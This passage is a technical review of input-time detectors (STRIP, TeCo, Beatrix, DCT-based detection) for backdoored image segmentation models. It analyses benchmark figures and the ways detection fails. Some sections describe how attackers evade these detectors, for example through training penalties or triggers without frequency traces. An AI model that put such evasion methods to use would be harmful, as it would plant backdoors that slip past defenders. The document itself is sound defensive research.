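Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP by computing the entropy at every pixel, which gives an entropy map, and then combining the map into one score for the image. They don't state how they combined it. The obvious choice is the average:

H = (1/HW) Σ H(i, j), summed over all i and j

where the H and W in the fraction are the image's height and width, and H(i, j) is the entropy at one pixel, averaged over the blends.

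Suppose a backdoor relabels cars as road, and a triggered scene is blended half and half with a clean scene from another street. Driving photographs tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top, so many pixels show the same class in both images, and the model is probably still sure of them. It is less sure where the classes differ, such as where a building overlaps a tree or a car overlaps a fence. Both patterns occur with or without the trigger. The trigger makes a difference mainly at the car pixels, where the model may confidently predict road if the backdoor still works in the blend.

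If half of the pixels are easy, with an average entropy of 0.2 bits, and the other half are confusing mixtures with an average of 1.2 bits, the image's average score is 0.70. If cars make up 7 per cent of the image, all in the confusing half, and the trigger cuts their entropy to 0.1, the score falls to 0.62. But a clean scene would also score 0.62 if 58 per cent of its pixels were easy instead of 50, and ordinary street scenes surely vary by more than that. A classifier, by contrast, makes only one prediction per blended image, so a trigger that controls this prediction determines the whole score.

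Measurements on unblended images support the assumption that the trigger leaves most of the output unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' model for the O2B attack had an mIoU of 0.631 on clean images and 0.628 on the non-victim pixels of triggered ones. For the basic version of IBA at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, Lan and colleagues measured corresponding values of 73.2 and 71.2 per cent. They attribute the small gap partly to the exclusion of the victim class from the second value.

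Blending may also stop the backdoor from working. Most BadSeg triggers are faint, with an opacity of 0.4 or 0.6, and an equal blend would halve that. Faintness alone probably wouldn't disable the backdoor, since STRIP detected nearly all the 90 per cent transparent triggers on CIFAR-10. But a segmentation backdoor also depends on recognising the victim, which the blend alters too. In the conditional attack, a red car superimposed on a grey wall is no longer very red, so the backdoor may not activate. Prediction entropy at the car's pixels would then be about the same as in a clean scene.

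### STRIP in the 2026 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues found that STRIP caught between 1.7 and 10.7 per cent of triggered inputs.

| Attack | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HBA | 2.6% | 0.45 |
| OFBA | 1.7% | 0.48 |
| IBA | 4.1% | 0.46 |
| O2O | 10.7% | 0.43 |
| O2B | 8.6% | 0.50 |
| B2O | 9.9% | 0.52 |
| B2B | 3.6% | 0.49 |
| Instance-level | 9.2% | 0.48 |
| Conditional | 8.0% | 0.49 |

The recall figures are hard to interpret on their own. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a percentile of the clean scores, as in the original method, but don't state which percentile. The false positive rates implied by their accuracy figures are also inconsistent, with some below zero. The AUC is a better guide. With 250 clean and 250 triggered inputs, a detector that scores images at random would get an AUC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95 per cent of tests. The AUCs for seven of the nine attacks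 are inside that range, and the AUC for HBA is at its edge. In Zhang and colleagues' entropy plots, the curves for clean and triggered inputs are also almost the same.

O2O has the highest recall in the table but the lowest AUC. Its AUC of 0.43 is unlikely to be due to chance, and it means that triggered inputs tended to have slightly higher entropy than clean ones, the opposite of what STRIP looks for. The blended trigger may be too weak to determine the prediction, so the model splits its probability between "car" and "person" where it would otherwise have given most of it to "car". Reversing the rule to flag high entropy would still make a poor detector, because the AUC is so close to 0.5.

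The small size of the victim region can't fully explain these results. B2B, which relabels sidewalk, usually changes far more of the picture than the instance-level attack, so if the averaging were the only problem, STRIP should do better on B2B. But recall was lower on B2B (3.6% against 9.2%), and the AUCs were nearly equal. Blending may destroy B2B's tiny trigger shapes, or the model's predictions for sidewalk pixels in a blend may already have fairly low entropy, which leaves little for the trigger to remove.

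Zhang and colleagues don't report the ASR on the blended images, which would help to separate these explanations. If it stayed near the undefended 0.93, the backdoor would still be working but STRIP's score would not reflect it. If it fell sharply, the entropy map would contain little trace of the backdoor, so combining its values differently would be unlikely to help.

### False acceptance rates in ConSeg

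Abbasi and colleagues tested STRIP on their own attack, ConSeg, in July 2025. They relabelled riders as road on Cityscapes, people as sidewalk on BDD100K, and people as cats on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that STRIP missed (the false acceptance rate) at three false positive rates. The last row gives the calculated share for a detector that flags images at random.

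| Dataset | Missed at 0.5% false positives | Missed at 1% | Missed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 100% | 100% | 99.99% |
| BDD100K | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PASCAL VOC | 100% | 100% | 98.27% |
| Random flagging | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

STRIP clearly fails here, but its miss rate near 100 per cent partly reflects the strict thresholds, at which any detector without useful information would miss at least 98 per cent. The results don't show that ConSeg is harder to detect than the attacks in the 2026 benchmark, where the AUCs were also near chance. The missed ConSeg inputs were still dangerous, with an ASR above 94 per cent at every threshold, whereas most of the images missed in the small CIFAR-10 model had lost their effect.

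STRIP did worse than random flagging, which is a little odd. On BDD100K it caught no triggered images, even when it flagged 2 per cent of clean ones. The choice of test images might explain this. ConSeg's trigger goes only into pictures that contain a victim and have a suitable place for the trigger, so triggered inputs are likely to be busy scenes with high entropy. If the clean set also included emptier streets, those would have the lowest entropy and STRIP would flag them instead. Testing each picture with and without the trigger would remove this difference, but Abbasi and colleagues don't describe how they chose the clean images.

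The figure of 99.99 per cent is also puzzling. It means that STRIP caught about one triggered input in 10,000, or at most one in 6,700 after allowing for rounding, but Cityscapes has only 5,000 finely labelled images. Abbasi and colleagues may have counted pixels, or tested each image several times with different blends.

### Conflicting results on IBA

Both groups also tested STRIP on IBA and got conflicting results. Abbasi and colleagues plotted the entropies of clean and triggered inputs and described the two distributions as clearly separable for IBA but not for ConSeg. Zhang and colleagues got a recall of 4.1 per cent and an AUC of 0.46. Lan and colleagues, who designed IBA, tested it only against fine-tuning and pruning, so their results don't resolve the disagreement.

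| | ConSeg (2025) | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Result for IBA | plot only | recall and AUC |
| Model | probably DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T |
| Dataset | not stated for the plot | BDD100K |
| Input size | 256 × 256 | not stated |
| Version of IBA | not stated | not stated |
| Trigger size | not stated | not stated |
| Method of combining the entropy map | not stated | not stated |

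A weak backdoor in the benchmark is an unlikely cause. IBA's attack success rate there was 83 per cent, close to the 85 per cent that Abbasi and colleagues measured on BDD100K with DeepLabV3+ and ResNet-50. They measured higher rates on their other two datasets, Cityscapes (94 per cent) and PASCAL VOC (99.5 per cent), so attack strength could matter a little if the plot came from one of those.

The architecture may play a part. Abbasi and colleagues' DeepLabV3+ models backdoored with IBA had an mIoU of 39 per cent on BDD100K, while Zhang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T models were above 60 per cent. A less accurate model might be less certain about ordinary blends, so a trigger could lower its entropy by more. Nobody has published a test of STRIP on both architectures with everything else held constant.

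Resolution could have a larger effect, because it changes how much of the image the trigger covers. Lan and colleagues' trigger covered about 0.6 per cent of the image. At the same size in pixels, it would cover 4.6 per cent of a 256 × 256 image and would probably remain effective in more of the blends. Abbasi and colleagues may have scaled the trigger down, in which case this explanation would be wrong.

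Their version of IBA also seems to have changed labels outside the victim class. They show an example in which a trigger near a dog makes the model label the dog as the target class, although the attack was meant to relabel only people. If that happened often, the trigger would have fixed the labels over a larger area and lowered the average entropy further. Lan and colleagues' own models kept nearly all of their accuracy on non-victim pixels, so this effect would be specific to the later implementation or to PASCAL VOC.

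The version of IBA with random labels in its masks could also make STRIP fail, but the benchmark's result doesn't support this explanation. A model trained on such masks may learn to become less certain across the whole image when it detects the trigger. Averaging the entropy map would not dilute this change, so the two distributions could separate clearly. But the triggered inputs would have the higher entropy, and STRIP flags only low values. The benchmark's AUC of 0.46 is too close to 0.5 for its model to have behaved this way. Zhang and colleagues also describe IBA as placing the trigger near the victim, which fits the version without random labels better.

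The way each group reduced the entropy map to a score could alone explain the conflicting results. Averaging over the whole image dilutes a local change. A score based on the lowest-entropy region might detect that change, but it might also pick up patches of clear sky, where entropy is low too.

The papers give enough detail to compare the attack strengths and, with some inference, the architectures. They don't give enough to check the more likely causes, which are the trigger size, the version of IBA and the method of combining the map. The benchmark's result is easier to use for now because it includes an AUC. Abbasi and colleagues report false acceptance rates only for their own attack, so their plot doesn't show how many IBA inputs STRIP would catch at a realistic threshold.

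## Testing whether predictions survive image corruptions consistently

TeCo also tests inputs to a running model, but it needs only the predicted label, whereas STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and a supply of clean images. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) designed it for classifiers in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*. They noticed that when a backdoored model is given a clean picture, the label tends to change at about the same level of damage whether the picture is corrupted by blur, noise or fog. But a picture containing the trigger may keep the target label through the worst level of one type of corruption and lose it at the mildest level of another.

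### The severity at which the label changes

TeCo applies 15 common corruptions to the input, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the model's label, or 6 if the label never changes. The detection score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers, and TeCo flags the image if the score is above a threshold.

The table shows invented results for a clean picture and a triggered one.

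| Corruptions | Clean picture | Triggered picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | 3, 3, 2 | 6, 6, 6 |
| Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| Snow, frost, fog, brightness | 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 2, 6, 6 |
| Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 6, 2, 1, 6 |
| **Standard deviation** | **0.71** | **2.24** |

The clean picture's numbers average 3.4 and the triggered picture's average 3.7, so the two labels are about equally robust overall. Only the spread of the numbers differs. Liu and colleagues suggest a spread threshold of 1 for defenders with no data to calibrate on, and that threshold would flag the triggered picture and pass the clean one.

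If a trigger survived every corruption, the picture would get fifteen 6s and a score of 0. TeCo therefore works only if some corruptions disable the trigger, whereas STRIP requires a robust trigger.

TeCo is also slow, which Liu and colleagues list as its main limitation. It can need 75 extra predictions per image, while ten were enough for STRIP on traffic signs. For a car camera running at ten frames a second, that could mean 750 extra segmentations every second.

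### Results on classifiers

Liu and colleagues ran seven attacks on five datasets, with two model architectures for each dataset. TeCo averaged an AUC of 0.943 and an F1 of 0.939, while STRIP's AUC averaged about 0.69 in the same tests. TeCo's lowest AUC was 0.682, for the simple BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer-based model. A patch covering 0.1 per cent of the image gave an AUC of 0.996, so a trigger's small size did not in itself prevent detection.

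*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) retested TeCo as a baseline for its own detector and reported somewhat lower average AUCs, between 0.86 and 0.91 on three datasets. For the Blend attack on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUC was only 0.675, compared with 0.935 in the original tests on a similar network.

TeCo needs a varied set of corruptions. With only one of the four groups in the table above, its average AUC was between 0.54 and 0.78. Noise mattered most. Removing the three noise corruptions lowered the average from 0.945 to 0.771, while removing any other group made little difference.

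The clean images in these tests responded more uniformly to corruption than the invented one above. With the threshold at zero, so that any spread counts as suspicious, TeCo still correctly identified 81 per cent of CIFAR-100 images as clean or poisoned on a convolutional network. About half of the test images were clean, so at least 62 per cent of the clean ones must have scored exactly zero. For each of those images, either all 15 corruptions changed the label at the same severity or none changed it. That is surprising for a set of corruptions that runs from mild brightening to heavy noise, and Liu and colleagues don't comment on it.

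One of the extra tests of TeCo is closer to segmentation than the rest. It used traffic-sign models trained so that the trigger shifts every class to a different one, which means the model has to recognise the sign as well as the trigger. TeCo's average AUC fell to 0.775, and STRIP's fell to 0.393. Segmentation backdoors also depend on the victim class, so there was reason to expect TeCo to lose some performance on masks before anyone tried it.

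### Why triggers might react unevenly

Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to how attackers train backdoored models. The model must label clean images correctly and give triggered ones the target label, and the easiest way to do both is to learn the trigger as a shortcut. A trigger is usually a simple, repetitive pattern, so it may survive corruptions that damage texture but not those that damage structure, or the reverse. An ordinary object has many textures and shapes, so its label should fade at a similar rate under all corruptions.

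Liu and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring, during training, the difference between a model's responses to corrupted clean images and corrupted triggered images. The difference grew as the model learnt the backdoor, but this correlation doesn't show that texture and structure are the reason. They call their explanation very likely and leave a formal theory to later work.

They also tried to defeat TeCo by adding a penalty on this difference to the training loss. Against BadNets, the penalty cut TeCo's AUC from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but it also cut the ASR from 95 per cent to between 30 and 74 per cent. With SSBA, which uses a faint trigger that differs from image to image, the lightest penalty cut the AUC from 0.87 to 0.59 and the ASR only from 97 to 92 per cent. The same setting failed on two other datasets, where the AUC stayed above 0.91. An attacker who can only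 poison data can't use this method, because it requires control of the training process.

### What counts as a changed mask

TeCo's rule checks whether a single label changes, but a segmentation model outputs hundreds of thousands of labels, and neither literal way of extending the rule to them works. If one changed pixel counts as a change, even the mildest corruption will nearly always cause one by moving a boundary somewhere, so every corruption gets a 1 and the score is 0. If every pixel has to change, that will almost never happen, so every corruption gets a 6 and the score is again 0.

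The test needs a rule for how much a mask must change to count as changed. An obvious choice is to compute the mIoU between the model's masks for the original and corrupted inputs, and to count the mask as changed when the mIoU falls below some cutoff. Object detectors, which output many boxes at once, raise a similar problem, and *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes a test built for them.

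This rule can miss the event that TeCo is supposed to record. Suppose a trigger causes cars to be labeled as road, and a mild blur disables the trigger without affecting anything else, so the cars reappear in the mask. If the two masks contain ten classes between them, car has an intersection over union of 0, road might have 0.9, and the other eight have 1, which gives an mIoU of 0.89. With a cutoff of 0.5, the mask counts as unchanged even though the blur has disabled the trigger. The recorded severity will instead be the level at which blur ruins the segmentation of the whole scene, which depends mostly on the scene.

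A higher cutoff, such as 0.9, would catch the switch, but it would also count much ordinary damage as a change, so many clean images would probably get a 1 for most corruptions. The right cutoff might not exist, and no published test has compared several.

The size of the victim region matters less here than for STRIP or ABL because mIoU weights every class equally. A single distant car that reappears lowers mIoU as much as a row of parked cars does, apart from the effect on the road class.

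### Two versions in the 2026 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues give two different descriptions of how they adapted TeCo. According to the main text, they applied the 15 corruptions, computed the mIoU between the original and the corrupted version, and flagged an image if its mIoU dropped by more than a threshold. In the appendix, which is closer to the original TeCo method, they count a prediction as "broken" when the mIoU between the two masks falls below a cutoff, and they look for high variance in the severity needed to break it. Neither description gives the cutoff, and the main text doesn't explain how they combined the results for 15 corruptions into one drop.

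The two versions can rank the same images in opposite orders. In an example with four corruptions and a cutoff of 0.5, image A is a clean but difficult night scene and image B contains the trigger.

| Image and corruption | mIoU at severities 1 to 5 | First broken at |
|---|---|---|
| A, all four corruptions | 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 2 |
| B, noise and fog | 0.9 at every severity | 6 (never) |
| B, blur and pixelation | 0.4 at every severity | 1 |

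Image A, the clean image, has an average mIoU of 0.32, a drop of 0.68 from a perfect match. Image B, the triggered image, averages 0.65, a drop of 0.35. If the version in the main text averages the drops, the clean image looks more suspicious. In the appendix version, image A scores 0 because all four of its numbers are 2, and image B scores 2.5 because its numbers are 6, 6, 1 and 1, so the triggered image looks more suspicious.

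Whether the benchmark tests TeCo's idea depends on which version Zhang and colleagues ran. The main-text version measures how fragile a prediction is, but TeCo's premise is that predictions on triggered images hold up unevenly across corruption types, not that they are more fragile. Results from that version would not really test the premise, and poor detection would be no surprise. Results from the appendix version would test it, subject to the choice of cutoff.

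### Recall at three thresholds

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at one, two or three standard deviations above the mean score. They don't publish false positive rates, but their accuracy and recall figures imply the rates in the table, assuming that TeCo flagged no clean images at the strictest threshold. The table omits their AUC figures because these change with the threshold, which a true AUC can't do.

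| Attack | Recall, 1 SD | False positives, 1 SD | Recall, 2 SD | False positives, 2 SD | Recall, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | 25% | 16% | 6.5% | 3.1% | 0% |
| OFBA | 24% | 12% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IBA | 31% | 16% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| O2O | 17% | 17% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 0% |
| O2B | 38% | 16% | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0% |
| B2O | 12% | 15% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0% |
| B2B | 14% | 17% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
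| Instance-level | 21% | 12% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Conditional | 27% | 13% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

By the same calculation, clean images make up between 52 and 67 per cent of the images in each test, although the appendix describes an even split.

TeCo does best on the O2B attack. At the loosest threshold, it detects 38 per cent of triggered inputs and wrongly flags about one in six clean images. These error rates are too high for filtering inputs in a car, but TeCo still does better than chance on this attack, while STRIP did not.

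The six attacks with recall clearly above the false positive rate all turn objects into background (the instance-level and conditional attacks in this test were variants of O2B). For O2O, B2O and B2B, recall is no higher than the false positive rate at the loosest threshold. Zhang and colleagues don't mention this pattern.

One possible reason is that object-to-background backdoors are more fragile. When Zhang and colleagues moved the trigger from the centre of the car to somewhere outside it, the attack success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.70 for the object-to-background attack, but only from 0.94 to 0.90 for the object-to-object attack. A backdoor that depends this much on the trigger's position might also fail sooner under blur or distortion.

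HBA doesn't fit this explanation well. Its backdoor has too little effect for a corruption to remove much of it, yet TeCo still flags 25 per cent of its triggered inputs against 16 per cent of clean images. The trigger may raise the score simply by damaging the image. HBA's black line is by far the most visible trigger in the benchmark, and a thick line across a scene might make even a model without a backdoor segment it less reliably. Running the same triggered images through a model trained on clean data would settle this. If their scores stayed high, TeCo would be reacting to the line rather than the backdoor.

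### A ceiling on the score

Recall of zero for every attack at three standard deviations looks like a total failure, but the threshold may have been impossible to reach.

In the original method, each of the 15 numbers lies between 1 and 6. Their standard deviation is largest when they split as evenly as possible between the two extremes, with seven at one end and eight at the other. The variance is then

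(6 − 1)² × (7/15) × (8/15) ≈ 6.22

and the standard deviation is about 2.49. (Dividing by 14 instead of 15, as some software does, gives 2.58.) No image can score higher, whatever trigger it contains.

If the scores used to set the threshold have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the three thresholds are 1.7, 2.2 and 2.7. Some images can then pass the lower two, but none can pass the highest, so recall at that threshold must be zero.

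This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues don't publish the mean or standard deviation of their scores. The limit of 2.49 applies only if they used the severity-based version in the appendix. The main-text version also has a limit, because mIoU can't drop by more than 1, but it would matter only if corruption already destroyed most of the typical mask.

The recall figures suggest that TeCo's scores may have some kind of ceiling. If the O2B scores followed a bell curve as wide as that of the clean scores and 38 per cent of them lay above one standard deviation, about 1 per cent, or four or five images in this test, would lie above three. TeCo flagged none at that threshold, for O2B or any other attack. These zeros are therefore weak evidence about the attacks. The recall figures at one and two standard deviations are more informative, and setting the threshold at a percentile of clean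 scores, as STRIP does, would have avoided the problem.

### TeCo against a natural-object trigger

Abbasi and colleagues tested TeCo against their ConSeg attack and reported AUC and F1 scores close to 50 per cent on Cityscapes, BDD100K and PASCAL VOC. They don't say what counts as a changed mask either, so their version of TeCo may differ from both versions in the benchmark.

The AUC is at chance level. The F1 is harder to interpret, because flagging every image in an evenly split test set would already give an F1 of 67 per cent. In the original TeCo paper, F1 and accuracy are identical to the last digit wherever Liu and colleagues report both, so their "F1" seems to be accuracy at the best threshold. If Abbasi and colleagues calculated F1 the same way, which is likely, their 50 per cent means that no threshold did better than guessing.

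ConSeg might have defeated TeCo on a classifier too. If Liu and colleagues are right that triggers react unevenly to corruptions because they are simple and repetitive, a natural trigger such as ConSeg's motorcycle should react much like the rest of the scene, leaving TeCo no unevenness to measure. Most of the benchmark's triggers are plain circles and triangles, which TeCo should handle best, so its poor results on the benchmark are better evidence of how it performs on segmentation than its results against ConSeg.

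Abbasi and colleagues give no TeCo results for IBA, whose Hello Kitty trigger is also artificial. Because they don't show their version of TeCo detecting any trigger, the ConSeg result could reflect the attack, the move to segmentation or a poor rule for comparing masks.

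## Looking for anomalies in feature and frequency statistics

Beatrix checks a model's internal features for unusual combinations, whereas STRIP and TeCo disturb the image and measure how the model's output responds. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), Ma, Wang and colleagues designed it for classifiers, mainly to catch "dynamic" backdoors, whose trigger differs from one image to the next. STRIP often misses these because it blends a second picture into the image, which tends to disable the trigger. In their tests on traffic signs, STRIP's recall was 87 per cent for fixed triggers and 23 per cent for dynamic ones.

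Frequency detection is simpler and ignores the model altogether. It looks for traces that a trigger leaves in the pixels.

### Gram matrices

A layer of a convolutional network outputs a stack of maps, or channels. Each channel records how strongly one learnt pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position in the image. If a layer has n channels and each covers m positions, its output for one image is an n × m matrix, v. The Gram matrix of that output is

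G = v vᵀ

To get the entry for channels a and b, G(a, b), multiply the two channels position by position and add up the products. The entry is large when both patterns appear strongly in the same places. Beatrix also uses higher-order versions:

Gᵖ = (vᵖ (vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p)

This calculation raises every value in v to the power p before the multiplication and takes the p-th root of every entry afterwards, which gives the strongest activations more weight. Ma and colleagues found that detection stopped improving beyond the fourth order, so most of their experiments use orders 1 to 4.

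Take a layer with two channels and four positions, and suppose a trigger makes the second pattern appear where the first one already was:

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | G(1,1) and G(2,2) | G(1,2) | G(1,2), order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 11 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Triggered image | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 0 | 11 | 11 | 9.11 |

Each channel contains the same four values in both images, so its average activation doesn't change. Only the entry that combines the two channels differs.

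### Comparison with clean images of the predicted class

The defender needs a few clean images of every class, 30 in most of the tests. For each Gram entry, Beatrix computes the median over the clean images of one class, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. These set a normal range:

min = median − 10 × MAD

max = median + 10 × MAD

An entry s has a deviation of 0 if it is inside the range, (min − s)/min if it is below, and (s − max)/max if it is above. The detection score is the average deviation over all distinct entries (n(n + 1)/2 for each order). Beatrix flags the image if its score is above a chosen percentile, such as the 95th, of the scores of held-out clean images.

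In the example, suppose G(1,2) has a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.1 over the clean images, which gives a range of 1 to 3. The triggered image's value of 11 has a deviation of 2.67. If the order-2 entry has a median of 1.41 and a MAD of 0.06, its deviation is 3.53. The other four entries haven't changed, so the score is (2.67 + 3.53)/6, or about 1.03. The clean image scores 0.

Beatrix compares each image with clean images of the class the model predicts. If a trigger makes a classifier label a cat as a truck, Beatrix compares the picture with clean trucks. The remaining cat features can then look abnormal, as can anything the trigger adds.

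### Results on classifiers

Beatrix detected 99.8 per cent of traffic-sign images with dynamic triggers and 99.0 per cent of those in CIFAR-10, and at least 95 per cent of the images it flagged were triggered. It did about as well with fixed triggers. The F1 of 91.1 per cent in the paper's summary is for a different task, identifying which of a model's classes carry a backdoor. Scoring an image took about 35 microseconds, compared with about 40,000 for STRIP.

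An attacker who controls the training process can weaken Beatrix by penalising differences between the Gram matrices of clean and triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty cut recall to 52 per cent at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The attack still succeeded 95 per cent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 90 per cent. A stronger penalty cut recall to 14 per cent but also cut accuracy on clean images to 70 per cent.

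Beatrix did much worse in a recent retest, even without such an attacker. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, used it as a baseline for filtering training data. Its average recall was 81 per cent on CIFAR-10, 37 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 54 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, with average false positive rates of 4, 4 and 11 per cent respectively. They poisoned at most 5 per cent of the training images, whereas Ma and colleagues had poisoned 10 per cent for their dynamic attack, which may explain part of the gap.

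One attack in the retest, TaCT, resembles a segmentation backdoor in that its trigger works only on images from a particular source class. Against TaCT, Beatrix's recall was 46.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, 35 per cent on Tiny ImageNet and 3.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 it flagged a larger share of the clean images (4.2 per cent) than of the poisoned ones.

Yang and colleagues argue that ordinary variation within a class can hide the effect of a trigger. Their detector, SCR, rebuilds each image's features as a weighted mixture of clean images from the same class and examines what the mixture can't reproduce. It caught at least 98 per cent of poisoned images in every setting. When they replaced the weighted mixture with a plain class average, average recall on Tiny ImageNet fell from 99.8 to 44 per cent. Variation within a class is therefore a serious problem even when each image has only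 one label.

### An image with no single class

Beatrix needs a single class for each image to choose its comparison group, but a street scene contains many. Zhang and colleagues tried two workarounds in the 2026 benchmark. The first assigns each image a "main class", the class covering the largest area in its ground-truth mask. The second uses one selected class, such as car, for every image.

The first workaround can't screen inputs to a deployed model, which come without masks. A practical version would use the largest class in the model's predicted mask. This would probably be the same class in most attacks, since relabelling a few cars as road rarely changes which class is largest.

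Grouping by main class also removes a contrast that helps Beatrix with classifiers. When a classifier labels a triggered cat as a truck, Beatrix groups the image with trucks, where it stands out. A triggered street scene still fits in the road group, so Beatrix has only the trigger and its local effects to detect. Zhang and colleagues overlook this role of the predicted class when they describe the original method as grouping samples by their ground-truth labels.

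The road group is also very broad. In BDD100K it could include empty motorways at night and crowded shopping streets in the rain, and their features would differ in many ways unrelated to a backdoor. In the two-channel example, if such variation raised the MAD of G(1,2) from 0.1 to 1, the normal range would extend up to 12, and the triggered image's value of 11 would count as normal.

The backdoor may also have little effect on the features. A Gram matrix sums over the whole image, so a small affected region changes it little. Brosch and Maag found that features in an internal layer can keep evidence of the victim class while the final output shows the target class, so a detector that inspects that layer might find little abnormal.

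Zhang and colleagues don't make clear exactly what they computed. Their main text describes a score "over feature maps for the class", which could mean features from that class's pixels only, but their appendix describes the class only as a way to group whole images. They also don't give the layer, the orders of the Gram matrices or the number of clean reference images, all of which could affect the results.

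### Beatrix in the 2026 benchmark

The table shows the results for 100 clean and 100 triggered images per attack. The false positive rates follow from the published accuracy and recall.

| Attack | Recall, main class | False positives, main class | Recall, car | False positives, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBA | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| OFBA | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| IBA | 10% | 7% | 20% | 14% |
| O2O | 8% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
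| O2B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B2O | 4% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| B2B | 6% | 4% | 55% | 24% |
| Instance-level | 7% | about 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Conditional | 5% | about 3% | 12% | 8% |

Two of the false positive rates are approximate because the published accuracies, 0.518 and 0.512, are impossible with 200 images. Zhang and colleagues also report an AUC for each test, but it equals the accuracy in every row. They evidently calculated it from the yes-or-no flags instead of the underlying scores, so it doesn't show how well Beatrix would do at other thresholds.

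With the main class, recall never exceeds 10 per cent and is never more than five percentage points above the false positive rate. Gaps of that size could easily be due to chance in samples of 100. So could the gap for IBA with the car class, where Beatrix flagged 20 triggered images and 14 clean ones.

B2B with the car class is the one clear exception. The test flags 55 per cent of triggered images and 24 per cent of clean ones, a difference far too large to be chance. That false positive rate is still too high for a usable detector. If the scores of triggered and clean images followed bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold with 5 per cent false positives would catch only about 21 per cent of the triggered images.

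### Why B2B stands out

Zhang and colleagues attribute the B2B result to the size of the region the attack changes. They argue that background makes up most of the pixels in these images, so a background-to-background attack shifts the features of the whole image more than other attacks do.

If that explanation were right, using the main class should also improve detection, since the main class is usually a large background region such as road. But with the main class, Beatrix's recall on B2B was only 6 per cent, with a false positive rate of 4 per cent. The explanation also doesn't explain why using the car class helped, since B2B relabels sidewalk as road and cars are neither the victim nor the target. O2O and O2B do relabel cars and place the trigger on the car itself, but the car version of Beatrix flagged nothing for those attacks.

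The zeros for O2O and O2B might result from how Zhang and colleagues located the cars. Both attacks relabel every car, so if they used the poisoned masks, the triggered images would have had no car region to score. B2B leaves the cars in the mask, so its images could still be scored, but this doesn't explain why it did so well.

The choice of test images could explain the B2B result. A B2B image has to contain a sidewalk, so it probably shows a city street, perhaps with parked cars. If the clean images included many motorways, Beatrix may have partly separated parked cars from moving traffic. The main-class version might not detect this difference because its road group already includes both kinds of scene.

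The trigger itself is another possible source of anomalies. B2B scatters several small shapes over the image, while the other BadSeg attacks use one. B2B depends on this spread, as its ASR was only 49 per cent with a single shape. Several shapes on a sidewalk could affect the features of cars parked beside it.

Zhang and colleagues do not report scores for the same sidewalk scenes without the trigger, or for the triggered scenes run through a model trained on clean data. Both controls would help here and would also clarify the STRIP and TeCo results.

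### Frequency detection

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. For a row of N pixels, x(0) to x(N − 1), the strength of wave u is

X(u) = c(u) Σ x(i) cos(π(2i + 1)u / 2N), summed over i

where c(0) is √(1/N) and c(u) is √(2/N) for every other u. For a whole image, the transform runs along each row and then down each column of the result.

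The table compares a smooth row of four pixels with the same row after a bright pixel replaces the third one:

| Pixels | X(0) | X(1) | X(2) | X(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 230 | −22.3 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 100, 110, 200, 130 | 270 | −44.0 | −40 | 50.7 |

The bright pixel raises the size of the fastest wave, X(3), from 1.6 to 50.7. Pasted patches can have a similar effect because they introduce sharp edges and patterns that don't match their surroundings. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that many existing triggers leave strong high-frequency traces that natural images lack. It also showed that attackers can design effective triggers without those traces.

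Abbasi and colleagues tested this approach on segmentation attacks by training a classifier to distinguish clean images from triggered ones using their DCTs. The figures are averages over their datasets.

| Attack | Trigger | AUC | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | Hello Kitty picture | 97% | 87% | 78% |
| FGBA | object already in the scene | 47% | 48% | 0.7% |
| ConSeg | object cut from another photograph | 55% | 49% | 0% |

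The detector ranks IBA's triggered images as more suspicious than clean ones almost every time. Its accuracy and F1 are lower, which suggests the threshold was badly placed on at least one dataset. For ConSeg, F1 is zero because the detector didn't correctly flag any triggered images.

Abbasi and colleagues don't describe the triggered images they used for training. If these contained the same Hello Kitty picture as the test images, the AUC of 97 per cent measures how well a defender can find a known trigger. A defender facing an unknown patch might do worse.

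### Visible patches and natural objects

In the 2026 benchmark, neither STRIP nor Beatrix did much better than chance on IBA. Yet a detector that doesn't use the model can easily find IBA's trigger, at least in Abbasi and colleagues' 256 × 256 images. The trigger is clearly visible, and the model-based methods fail because their scores don't capture its effect. For crude patches, a defender may do better to inspect the image first.

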